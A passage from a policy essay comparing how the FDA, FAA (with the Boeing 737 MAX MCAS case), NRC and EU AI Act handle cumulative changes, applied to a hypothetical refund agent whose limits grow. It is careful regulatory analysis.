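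*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends using change plans in surgery to refine algorithms, optimise performance and improve safety. These aims don't require a robot to take decisions away from the surgeon. But refining an algorithm that suggests where to cut could gradually make surgeons more willing to follow it, and a plan that measured only accuracy would not detect that change.

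Something similar could happen with Fibresolve even if its intended use stays the same. The more often the software is right, the more readily specialists may accept its results without examining the scan closely. The FDA listed overreliance among the device's risks but specified only labelling to reduce it. None of the published acceptance criteria cover how often specialists disagree with the software, so specialists could in practice leave much of the decision to it without affecting whether it meets those criteria.

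A shop that followed the FDA's approach could use a plan to retrain its refund agent or connect it to another order system, but not to let it cancel subscriptions without approval. Whether the plan could raise the refund limit from $50 to $62.50 depends on how the shop words the agent's intended use. If that use is to issue refunds of up to $50 while staff decide on larger ones, the raise changes the intended use, so the plan can't include it. If it is to issue refunds "within the limit set by the shop", the plan can include a raise to $62.50 or to $298.

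## The Boeing 737 MAX and the rule on changed aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during flight tests. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Aviation already had a rule for adding up successive changes to an aircraft, and investigators found that Boeing and its regulator had followed it.

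### When a changed aircraft may keep old requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after finding that it meets the airworthiness requirements, which the agency keeps tightening. A manufacturer that changes a certified design usually applies to amend the certificate. The changed product rule (14 CFR 21.101) then determines which edition of the requirements the changed design must meet. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the agency adopted the rule because manufacturers were developing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones.

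The current rule, published in the eCFR as *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires by default that a change and the areas it affects meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use earlier requirements if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. It may also use them for parts that the change doesn't affect, and where the newest requirements would be impractical or add little safety.

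A change is automatically significant if the aircraft doesn't keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular for manufacturers, gives the example of adding cabin pressurisation to an aircraft that had none. The FAA applies these criteria to the aircraft as a whole, so a change to one system counts only if it alters the whole aircraft, as electronic flight controls might. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* sets a higher threshold, for changes so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again.

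Under this rule, a manufacturer that decides a major change isn't significant must still show that the change meets the older requirements, and the FAA makes the final classification. The FDA's test for medical devices, by contrast, lets a manufacturer skip the review by deciding that a change isn't significant. The FAA is also more willing to give numerical thresholds. For small aeroplanes, it lists an increase of more than 10% in the maximum cabin pressure difference as significant.

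The FAA has a good reason for letting manufacturers keep some old requirements. It argues that it makes little sense to force changes on a well-understood design with an acceptable service record merely to comply with a new standard. But the service record has to be relevant to the hazard that the new standard addresses. Years of safe flights by earlier 737s couldn't show that a function they didn't have was safe.

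### Counting earlier changes

In an example from the FAA's circular, a manufacturer applies for a 5% increase in an aircraft's weight after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. If neither earlier change led to newer requirements, the FAA treats the application as one for an increase of about 12%. It also adds up other changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust or fuselage length.

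The count restarts only when the manufacturer brings the affected area up to newer requirements. This is stricter than the FDA's rule, under which each clearance resets the baseline. Under the aircraft rule, the refund shop's reviewers couldn't reset the baseline to $122 just by approving the fourth raise. They would also have to make sure the agent met the shop's newer safety requirements. A quick approval would therefore be less useful, but only if somebody had kept improving those requirements.

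Different parts of an aircraft can have different starting points for counting changes. The FAA gives the example of a model X-300, derived from an X-200 that was derived from an X-100. If the requirement for damage tolerance has stayed at the X-100's level, a manufacturer that changes the X-300 in a way that affects damage tolerance has to count the relevant changes since the X-100.

The FAA also tries to prevent manufacturers from splitting up a large change. A manufacturer that plans to reach its goal through several changes should describe them all in the first application, and the FAA classifies them together. If the FAA discovers such a sequence later, it reconsiders its classification. A design may also change during a project, as MCAS did. Under the circular, these changes "may require re-evaluation of the certification basis", but only those that matter at the product level may lead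 to a new classification.

### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led Boeing to add MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like the older models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) puts more weight on the risk that, without MCAS, the aircraft would not meet the FAA's requirements for handling at high speed. The FAA had assembled the review team after the crashes from its own specialists and those of NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

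MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct that too. According to news reports after the crashes, a single activation could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees in the earlier design and up to 2.5 degrees in the final one. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, said MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

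MCAS could activate repeatedly, so the limit on each activation didn't limit the total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes more than 20 activations on Lion Air flight 610 and four on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The refund agent's $50 limit would have the same weakness if the shop didn't also limit the number of refunds.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as separate safety issues.

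### The pilots as the safeguard

Boeing counted on the pilots to stop a mistaken MCAS activation. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes a pilot needs one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which the pilots should have been able to overcome.

The larger limit made Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would act much more important. At the same speed, a limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the stabilizer after about 2.2 seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to act. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabilizer could keep moving for more than nine seconds unless the pilots intervened.

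The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for pilot response times. A NASA study had measured much longer response times among working airline pilots, even for events they expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, but a crew on an ordinary flight may first have to interpret several alarms at once. Boeing reasoned that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

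On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record that they had used the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. An organisation that relies on people to stop its agent needs to record each time they do, because a successful rescue can otherwise hide the fault.

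### The analyses that Boeing didn't repeat

Boeing gave each version of the MCAS software requirements a letter. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added the low-speed values and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks, failures or safety for any version after C. (Engineers may have discussed the later versions without writing an analysis.)

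| Analysis or document | What Boeing did |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment of the system | Stopped updating it at Revision C |
| Analysis of faulty angle-of-attack sensors in combination with other failures | Didn't update it after introducing MCAS |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment for the FAA | Didn't add the extension to low speed |
| Crew workload when a sensor fails and MCAS activates | Never assessed it completely |
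| Human-factors requirement for cockpit equipment | Never assessed MCAS against it |

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Its analysis of sensor failures covered only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing already rated this combination as catastrophic and concluded that MCAS couldn't make the result worse. But false readings from a single sensor are a more likely failure, and MCAS had made that failure far more dangerous.

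Boeing's calculation of the probability of a failure was also sensitive to where MCAS operated. A malfunction that Boeing classed as hazardous could have a probability of at most one in ten million. To meet this target, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

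The system could therefore fail at a thousand times the target rate. The review team objected that the FAA had intended the second figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. The method also becomes unreliable when a function's scope expands. If a function starts to operate in conditions ten times as common, the same failure rate produces ten times the risk.

### What the FAA knew

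The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general who oversees the FAA, published a timeline of the certification. FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that MCAS had changed, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general they hadn't known, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents on the modifications, which significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose.

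The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar conclusion from Boeing's files. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. An FAA reader wouldn't have learned from them which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The draft pilot manual had included information about MCAS, but it was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that judged training needs didn't fully understand MCAS.

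The FAA also had few people to look for the problem. It had authorised a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and the FAA office overseeing them had a staff of 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to the Boeing unit. The review team found signs of undue pressure on members of this unit. The FAA formally made the final decisions, but it relied largely on Boeing's judgement about MCAS, much as the FDA relies on a device manufacturer's judgement when the manufacturer decides not to file.

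### The derivative aircraft and the expanded function

Two things went wrong with the 737 MAX, and fixing one wouldn't necessarily fix the other. The first was that the FAA had no criterion for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety requirements. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA had certified the original in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a derivative, and that FAA staff had no doubt about it. The changed product rule counts changes cumulatively but doesn't limit how many times a manufacturer may amend a certificate.

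The review team also criticised the guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new certificate, because it concentrates on large structural changes and doesn't treat new software or a different role for the crew as substantial. These two kinds of change matter most for an AI agent.

Boeing's handling of cockpit alerts shows a drawback of keeping old requirements. The company obtained exceptions from the latest alerting rule partly because differences between the MAX and the previous model might confuse pilots. That concern was fair for pilots who knew the older aircraft, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had started directly on the MAX.

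The second failure was that Boeing didn't reassess MCAS after expanding it. Certifying the MAX as a new aircraft type wouldn't have corrected this. It would have brought in newer alerting rules, which might have helped the pilots, but the FAA had already applied the latest edition of its main requirement for system safety analysis to the MAX, so Boeing could still have submitted an analysis that stopped at Revision C.

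MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't alter them, so they weren't an area "affected by the change". The FAA had put this wording into the rule in 2012, replacing "changed product". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the purpose was to assess a change and its effects rather than certify the whole aircraft again. Members of the review team recommended adding areas that affect the change. Under this recommendation, if the refund shop raised its agent's limit, it would also have to check the unchanged database of orders, because a wrong entry could now cause a larger loss.

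HSToday reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. According to AJOT, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the leading Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, responded similarly to the 2020 timeline, saying that the FAA had followed its process but had to re-evaluate its assumptions.

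### A fixed baseline for MCAS

If the FAA had required Boeing to use Revision C as a fixed baseline and to repeat the safety assessment once the authority of MCAS had at least doubled, Boeing would have had to repeat it. The limit for one activation reportedly grew to about 4.2 times the baseline.

Comparing each version with the previous one would probably have worked too. Boeing added the low-speed values in a single revision, and if the larger limit came with them, the change from C to D was big enough to trigger a review on its own. MCAS is therefore a poor example of growth through many small steps. The problem was that nobody was required to compare the function with the version Boeing had last analysed.

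A baseline without a clear threshold might not have helped. Boeing's engineers considered whether the low-speed extension mattered and decided that it didn't. Under a test as open as the FDA's "significantly affect", they could have written down the same reasoning and continued. They also didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used it, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review found important differences between the two versions. A numerical threshold, or a rule that required a review whenever MCAS gained a new range of speeds, would have left less room for such judgements.

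It is less certain that a review would have prevented the crashes. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thought a formal paper on the unusual use of the stabilizer would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. But Boeing's assumptions about how crews respond to a faulty sensor came from earlier aircraft. A comparison with Revision C would have shown no change in those assumptions, so reviewers could have accepted them again.

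The baseline would therefore have to include each assumption about human intervention and how much harm that intervention is supposed to prevent. If the refund shop's reviewers assume that staff will stop a fraud within an hour, an agent that can make 20 refunds of $50 an hour can lose at most $1,000. Doubling both limits raises that to $4,000, so four times as much money depends on the same assumption. If staff actually take eight hours to notice, the loss at the higher limits could reach $32,000.

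The changed product rule contains a version of this idea, since a change is significant if it invalidates the assumptions used for certification. The review team found that MCAS had invalidated assumptions about how crews would respond to some sensor failures. But the criterion works only if someone checks the assumptions, and it applies to the aircraft as a whole. Classifying a change as significant directly triggers newer requirements, but it does not directly require the manufacturer to repeat every analysis the change has made outdated.

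### The rule since the 2020 reform law

Section 21.101 has changed little since Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification at the end of 2020. The eCFR edition of 17 August 2026 lists only one later amendment, from February 2024. Compared with the 2019 wording in LegalFix's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the opening paragraph now also refers to part 38, which contains fuel-efficiency standards. The rule still covers "the change and areas affected by the change", but not areas that affect the change, which members of the review team wanted to add. It still has no criterion for when a design is too old to amend.

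Neither section 21.101 nor the FAA's 2016 circular expressly requires a manufacturer to repeat the safety analysis of an automated function when that function gains authority. The FAA still listed the circular as active in May 2026, including the example of the 12% weight increase and the guidance on changes made during a project. The FAA can change how it supervises manufacturers without amending either document, so it might handle another MCAS differently.

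## Nuclear plant changes and limits on added risk

A nuclear power plant's operator replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and corrects old calculations for as long as the plant runs. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the operator make many of these changes without approval. The FAA measures an aircraft's changes against an older design, but under 50.59 the baseline moves with each change the operator makes. For changes that do need approval, the NRC also has a method for estimating how much each one adds to the chance of a serious accident.

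### When the operator needs approval

Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and the calculations showing that it would withstand certain accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out when an operator must obtain a licence amendment before departing from that description. It always needs one to change the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also needs one if a change meets any of eight criteria, two of which share a row here:

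| Subject | The operator needs an amendment if the change would |
|---|---|
| Accident frequency | Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent |
| Equipment | Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely |
| Consequences (two criteria) | More than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident or a malfunction |
| New accidents | Make a different type of accident possible |
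| New malfunctions | Make a malfunction with a different result possible |
| Barriers | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| Methods | Depart from a method of evaluation in the report |

The procedures in the report include what staff are expected to do and how quickly. An operator that wants to give its staff longer to respond to a fault must therefore consider the effect on safety, even if it changes no equipment. If the refund shop adopted this approach, the description that the reviewers approved would include its assumption that staff would stop a fraud within an hour.

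The operator applies the criteria itself, as a device manufacturer does when it decides whether to file with the FDA. The NRC explains that only adverse changes could meet the criteria, so the operator first screens out changes that have no adverse effect. For the rest, it keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months. The NRC therefore learns of the kind of change that a device manufacturer might never report to the FDA, though often after the operator has made it.

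### What counts as minimal

Before 1999, an operator needed approval for any change that "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present criteria, explains that a strict reading of the old wording had burdened the industry without a clear benefit to safety. The Commission therefore decided to allow minimal increases without approval.

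It gave no number for accident frequency. An increase can count as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. If the effect is so small or uncertain that nobody could reasonably conclude that the frequency has risen, the operator may treat it as no increase. This is sensible for a single change, but twenty increases that are each too small to detect may add up to one that matters. The operator benefits from uncertainty, just as the manufacturer benefits from a small test sample under China's rule for retrained medical software.

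The NRC was more exact about consequences, which it measures as the radiation dose that people would receive in an accident. If *d* is the current calculated dose and *L* the regulatory limit, a change may add at most

0.1 × (*L* − *d*)

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline value that the NRC has set for some accidents. For an accident while handling fuel, the limit for the thyroid is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 75. For staff in the control room, the limit for the whole body is 5 rem. The NRC's examples work out as follows:

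| Accident | Dose before and after (rem) | Largest permitted increase (rem) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling | 50 → 70 | 25 | No approval needed |
| Fuel handling | 25 → 65 | 27.5 | Approval needed |
| Loss of coolant, control room | 4 → 4.5 | 0.1 | Approval needed |

The permitted step shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. If an operator takes the largest step every time, and no guideline value applies, the dose after *n* changes is

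*d*ₙ = *L* − (*L* − *d*₀) × 0.9ⁿ

Starting from 25 rem with a limit of 300, the dose reaches 52.5 rem after one change, about 168 after seven and about 267 after twenty. It never reaches 300, but the operator can use up more than half of the original margin in seven changes without asking the NRC.

The refund shop could use the same formula. With a limit of $50 and a ceiling of $150, it could raise the limit by at most $10 without a review, so its usual 25% raise, or $12.50, would be too large. Eight maximum raises would bring the limit to about $107, compared with $298 after eight 25% raises.

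The NRC made one exception, for doses already above the guideline. It regards a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculation, so an operator may raise the calculated dose from 77 to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2. The example doesn't show whether the operator could later make a second change without approval, from 77.1 to 77.2, which would again be an increase of only 0.1 rem compared with the plant at that time.

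### A baseline that absorbs earlier changes

Operators compare each change with the safety analysis report "as updated". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that version includes revisions from the operator's own evaluations since it last sent the NRC an update. Operators of non-power reactors didn't have to submit updates in 1999, but the NRC noted that year that they also had to judge changes against "the existing facility" rather than the one originally licensed.

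In the terms used for medical devices, this is close to last-version comparison. Unlike a device manufacturer, the operator judges its fourth change against a plant that already includes the first three, even if the NRC reviewed none of them. The rule sets neither a fixed numerical limit nor a fixed baseline for accident frequency, so it does little to stop small increases from accumulating.

The dose limits stay fixed when the plant changes, and an operator can't exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, without approval. Below such a limit, the operator has a lot of freedom. In one of the NRC's examples, the report states that emergency pumps deliver 700 gallons of water a minute, but a test finds that they now deliver only 500. The operator calculates that 500 is still enough to keep every barrier within its limits, so it may keep the weaker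 pumps and correct the report. The baseline for later changes is then 500.

A moving baseline also has the advantage of protecting improvements, though some operators complained about this. Suppose that an improvement cuts the dose from a fuel-handling accident from 50 to 20 rem, and a later change would return it to 50. The increase of 30 rem is more than a tenth of the remaining margin, which is 28 rem, so the operator needs approval. If the baseline had stayed at 50 rem, the later change would not count as an increase. The Reset rule protected improvements in much the same way in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

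The NRC recognised that minimal increases might add up. Its 1998 proposal would have required operators to describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the safety margins, so that NRC staff could assess the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary. They said it would force them to put numbers on increases they had judged only in words. The NRC agreed that the burden wasn't justified, given the new criteria and the existing duty to update the report, and dropped the requirement.

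The objection was fair, because unmeasured increases can't be added up. But it also means that neither the operator nor the NRC would necessarily know the total. The NRC could have asked operators for the numbers they already had, which often included doses, and for a periodic expert judgement on the rest.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, wrote NEI 96-07, the detailed guidance for the new rule. In a final draft, the institute described the guidance as a refinement of longstanding practice and expected the new rule to save resources for both the industry and the NRC. The NRC endorsed the guidance in November 2000.

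The same year, a speaker at a meeting of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety reported a related concern that separate changes the agency itself approves might draw on the same safety margins. A reviewer who checks only that each change leaves its own margin intact won't notice that the overall risk is growing.

### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

An operator can also make a plant look safer by changing its calculation method. Without a rule on methods, it could first adopt a more favourable one and then show that a later change to the plant still met every limit. The NRC closed this loophole in 1999 by making a departure from an evaluation method a separate criterion.

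The operator may modify a method without approval if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, and may switch to one that the NRC has approved for the same purpose. In one of the agency's examples, an operator calculating the stress an earthquake would put on its pipes wants to assume that they damp the shaking by 2% instead of 0.5%. This lowers the calculated stress without any change to the pipes. The operator needs approval unless the NRC has already accepted the 2% figure as part of another method and the operator adopts all of that method's assumptions.

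The refund shop would need a similar rule. Suppose staff audit the agent's refunds and find 1% wrong, then an AI model takes over the audits and finds 0.4% wrong. The agent may not have improved. The shop should run both audits on the same refunds before it uses the lower figure to justify a higher limit.

Southern California Edison relied on 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in California between 2009 and 2011. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes carrying hot water from the reactor, which heats the separate water around them until it boils. The new generators, built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had more tubes than the old ones, used a different alloy and had no central supporting column. Edison obtained amendments to some technical specifications but didn't ask the NRC to approve the new design as a whole.

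In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use. Tubes had vibrated and worn against each other, partly because Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam flowing around them. Edison shut the plant permanently in 2013. It maintained that it had applied 50.59 correctly, but NRC inspectors questioned whether it had properly assessed changes in its calculation methods. In 2014, the agency's inspector general concluded that earlier inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's screening.

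A full licence review would have let the NRC consider all the design changes together. It might not have prevented the leak, since the reviewers could have accepted the same faulty prediction of steam speeds. As with MCAS, deciding that a change needs a review helps only if the reviewers question the right assumption.

### Added risk and total risk

Some operators wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define "minimal" with figures from its Regulatory Guide 1.174. The agency refused because it had written the guide for changes that its staff review, and because 50.59 covers a narrower set of accidents than the guide does. The guide's current edition, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), still excludes changes that an operator makes without approval.

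The guide relies on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers model the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each would occur and add up the results. It uses two measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. Large early release frequency covers accidents in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before measures to protect people nearby take effect.

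| Added core damage frequency (per year) | Added large early release frequency (per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Doesn't normally consider it |

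A change must meet both sets of figures and keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection. The operator must also monitor its effects.

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one accident in 14,000 years. The operator proposes four changes over several years, each adding 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the large early release figures stay within their limits. The first three changes raise the total to 7.8, 8.6 and 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC can consider them. The fourth, equally large, would bring it to 10.2 × 10⁻⁵, just above the threshold of 10⁻⁴. The operator would have to reduce risk elsewhere in the plant first or persuade the NRC to make an exception.

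A series of smaller changes is harder to stop. If each change adds only 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, it falls in the lowest range, where the operator need not calculate the total. The thirty-fourth such change would push this plant past 10⁻⁴. Under the guide, operators should look for ways to lower the risk if there are signs that the total is considerably above that figure, and the decision process should "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes. Without that tracking, an operator could split a change of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which the NRC wouldn't normally consider, into two of 8 × 10⁻⁶.

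Changes made under 50.59 should also eventually appear in the total, because the risk model has to represent the plant as built and operated. The next request for approval then starts from a higher total. This partly corrects the weakness in 50.59, if the model is detailed enough to register small changes and somebody keeps it up to date.

The NRC describes the boundaries between the ranges as approximate and keeps some discretion when it reviews a request. When operators approve changes themselves under a process based on these figures, the limits are firm, and any change that exceeds them has to go to the NRC. This is a good arrangement for AI agents too. A team that widens its own agent's permissions should face a firm limit, and only an independent reviewer should be able to make exceptions.

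Operators may combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk. But the NRC doesn't let them trade a higher risk from fairly common events for a lower risk from rare ones such as earthquakes. It also prefers engineered safeguards and asks operators not to rely too heavily on actions by staff. By the same reasoning, if the refund shop's payment software could enforce an hourly maximum, the shop shouldn't justify a higher limit by promising that staff will watch more closely.

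### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The criteria in section 50.59 have so far survived a broad effort to rewrite nuclear regulation. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to review all its regulations and revise them wholesale, but the Code of Federal Regulations edition of 9 July 2026 lists no amendment to section 50.59 after December 2024.

Operators may now have another way to evaluate changes. PolicyRisk's regulatory news summary, *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, reports that the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.261 took effect on 11 June 2026. In it, the NRC accepts an industry method, NEI 22-05, with some clarifications, as an alternative to the criteria in 50.59.

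Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing reactors, still allows changes that minimally increase the consequences of accidents, according to a copy published by CustomsMobile in May 2026. It adds that a change may not cause more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth, meaning the plant's successive layers of protection. A similar limit would help if a shop removed an AI agent's approval step, spending cap and fraud check one after another. But the baseline in Part 53 also includes changes made since the last update, so each layer could still become a little weaker every time.

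### The missing unit of risk

A limit on total added risk can catch problems that comparing versions misses, but only if the risks of different changes can be measured in the same unit. For example, nuclear engineers can estimate how much a weaker pump or a longer repair time adds to the frequency of core damage. They can do this because most of the danger in a reactor comes from the core, and because they have failure records for pumps, valves and other parts.

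The refund agent has no equivalent of core damage. The shop can estimate the expected loss from mistaken refunds in dollars, but the same agent might also reveal a customer's address to an abusive former partner. Any dollar value the shop put on that disclosure would be arbitrary, and a low one would let it hide a serious risk to customers within its budget for refund losses. Even the NRC sets separate limits for core damage and large early releases. The shop could likewise set one limit for money, another for the number of customers whose data the agent can reach, and a third for actions that nobody can undo.

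The frequencies would still be hard to estimate. Years of running a pump give some indication of how often similar pumps will fail, but an agent's record may be of little use once the shop replaces the underlying model. The agent's failures also aren't independent, since a trick that works on one customer account may work on thousands. People look for such tricks deliberately, and the shop would learn little about new ones from simulated attacks.

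The NRC faced a milder version of this problem in 1999, when a commenter asked it to extend the new flexibility to gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium. It declined because much less was known about how those plants had been designed. In the NRC's view, a process for controlling changes can succeed only if people understand the basis of the design. Most organisations that deploy agents know less about how their agents fail than reactor operators know about how their pumps fail, so they have a stronger case for fixed caps on money, access and running time than for a single budget of estimated risk.

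## Planned changes in the EU AI Act and reference models in its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, can describe future changes when it first assesses the system and then make them without a new assessment. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but most providers under the AI Act assess their own plans.

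High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Providers must show in a conformity assessment that these systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Software that filters job applicants counts as high-risk. The refund agent probably would not, because the Act's list doesn't include customer refunds.

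### Planned and unplanned changes

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect compliance with the requirements or modify the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and a customer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

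Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system aren't substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. As with the FDA's change plans, the first assessment already covers these changes. Without the exemption, a system that adjusts itself to new data might need a new assessment every few days.

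It is less clear whether a provider's plan can cover changes that its engineers make by hand. The definition excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, whatever the type of system, but the exemption mentions only learning systems. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes learning systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The exemption seems unnecessary if the definition already excludes every planned change, but the words "foreseen or planned" would have little effect if only learning systems benefit.

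CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adopts the broader reading. In one example, a provider recalibrates hospital software on data from more recent patients under a plan declared in advance. CERRE considers this unlikely to be a substantial modification, even though the provider itself releases the update. The broader reading seems better because the definition applies to every kind of AI system. But it remains an interpretation, and no authority has had to enforce either reading because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

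### Who reviews the plan and what it must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must include. Point 2(f) requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires the testing procedures, the measures used and signed test reports, including those for the planned changes.

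| Question | FDA change plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan? | The FDA | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| How specific must it be? | A small number of specific, testable changes | A "detailed description" |
| Must it set acceptance criteria? | Yes, and a change that fails them can't go ahead | Not expressly |
| Does it cover the changes together? | Yes, in the impact assessment | Not expressly |

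The first difference matters most because, for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself by internal control, without a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products). Such a provider could plan a series of large increases in an agent's autonomy, approve the plan itself and later rely on that approval. Nobody outside the company has to read the plan beforehand, though a national authority might object afterwards.

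When a notified body is involved, it examines proposed changes to the provider's quality management system and decides whether they require a reassessment, according to Annex VII as reproduced on the legal website Springlex.

CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition leaves room for later changes. The requirement for detail should limit this, since a statement like "we may reduce human review as performance improves" gives little detail. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and a provider that assesses itself also makes that judgment.

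### Changes that add up

The definition ties planned changes to the initial assessment, which works like a fixed baseline until a new conformity assessment resets it. But for unplanned changes, it refers to "a change" and its effect on compliance, without specifying whether the provider must also count earlier changes that were too small to matter on their own.

CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would be much like the FDA's cumulative-change rule. CERRE presents it as an option to weigh against the extra burden on companies.

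The Act has some protection against creep. Its requirements apply to the system as it is now, so a provider can't defend an inaccurate system by showing that each version was almost as good as the last. But where a requirement sets no number, people can disagree about when the system has stopped complying. It is also uncertain whether improvements count, because the definition covers changes by which compliance "is affected", not just those that weaken it. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE recommends as a model, the test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.

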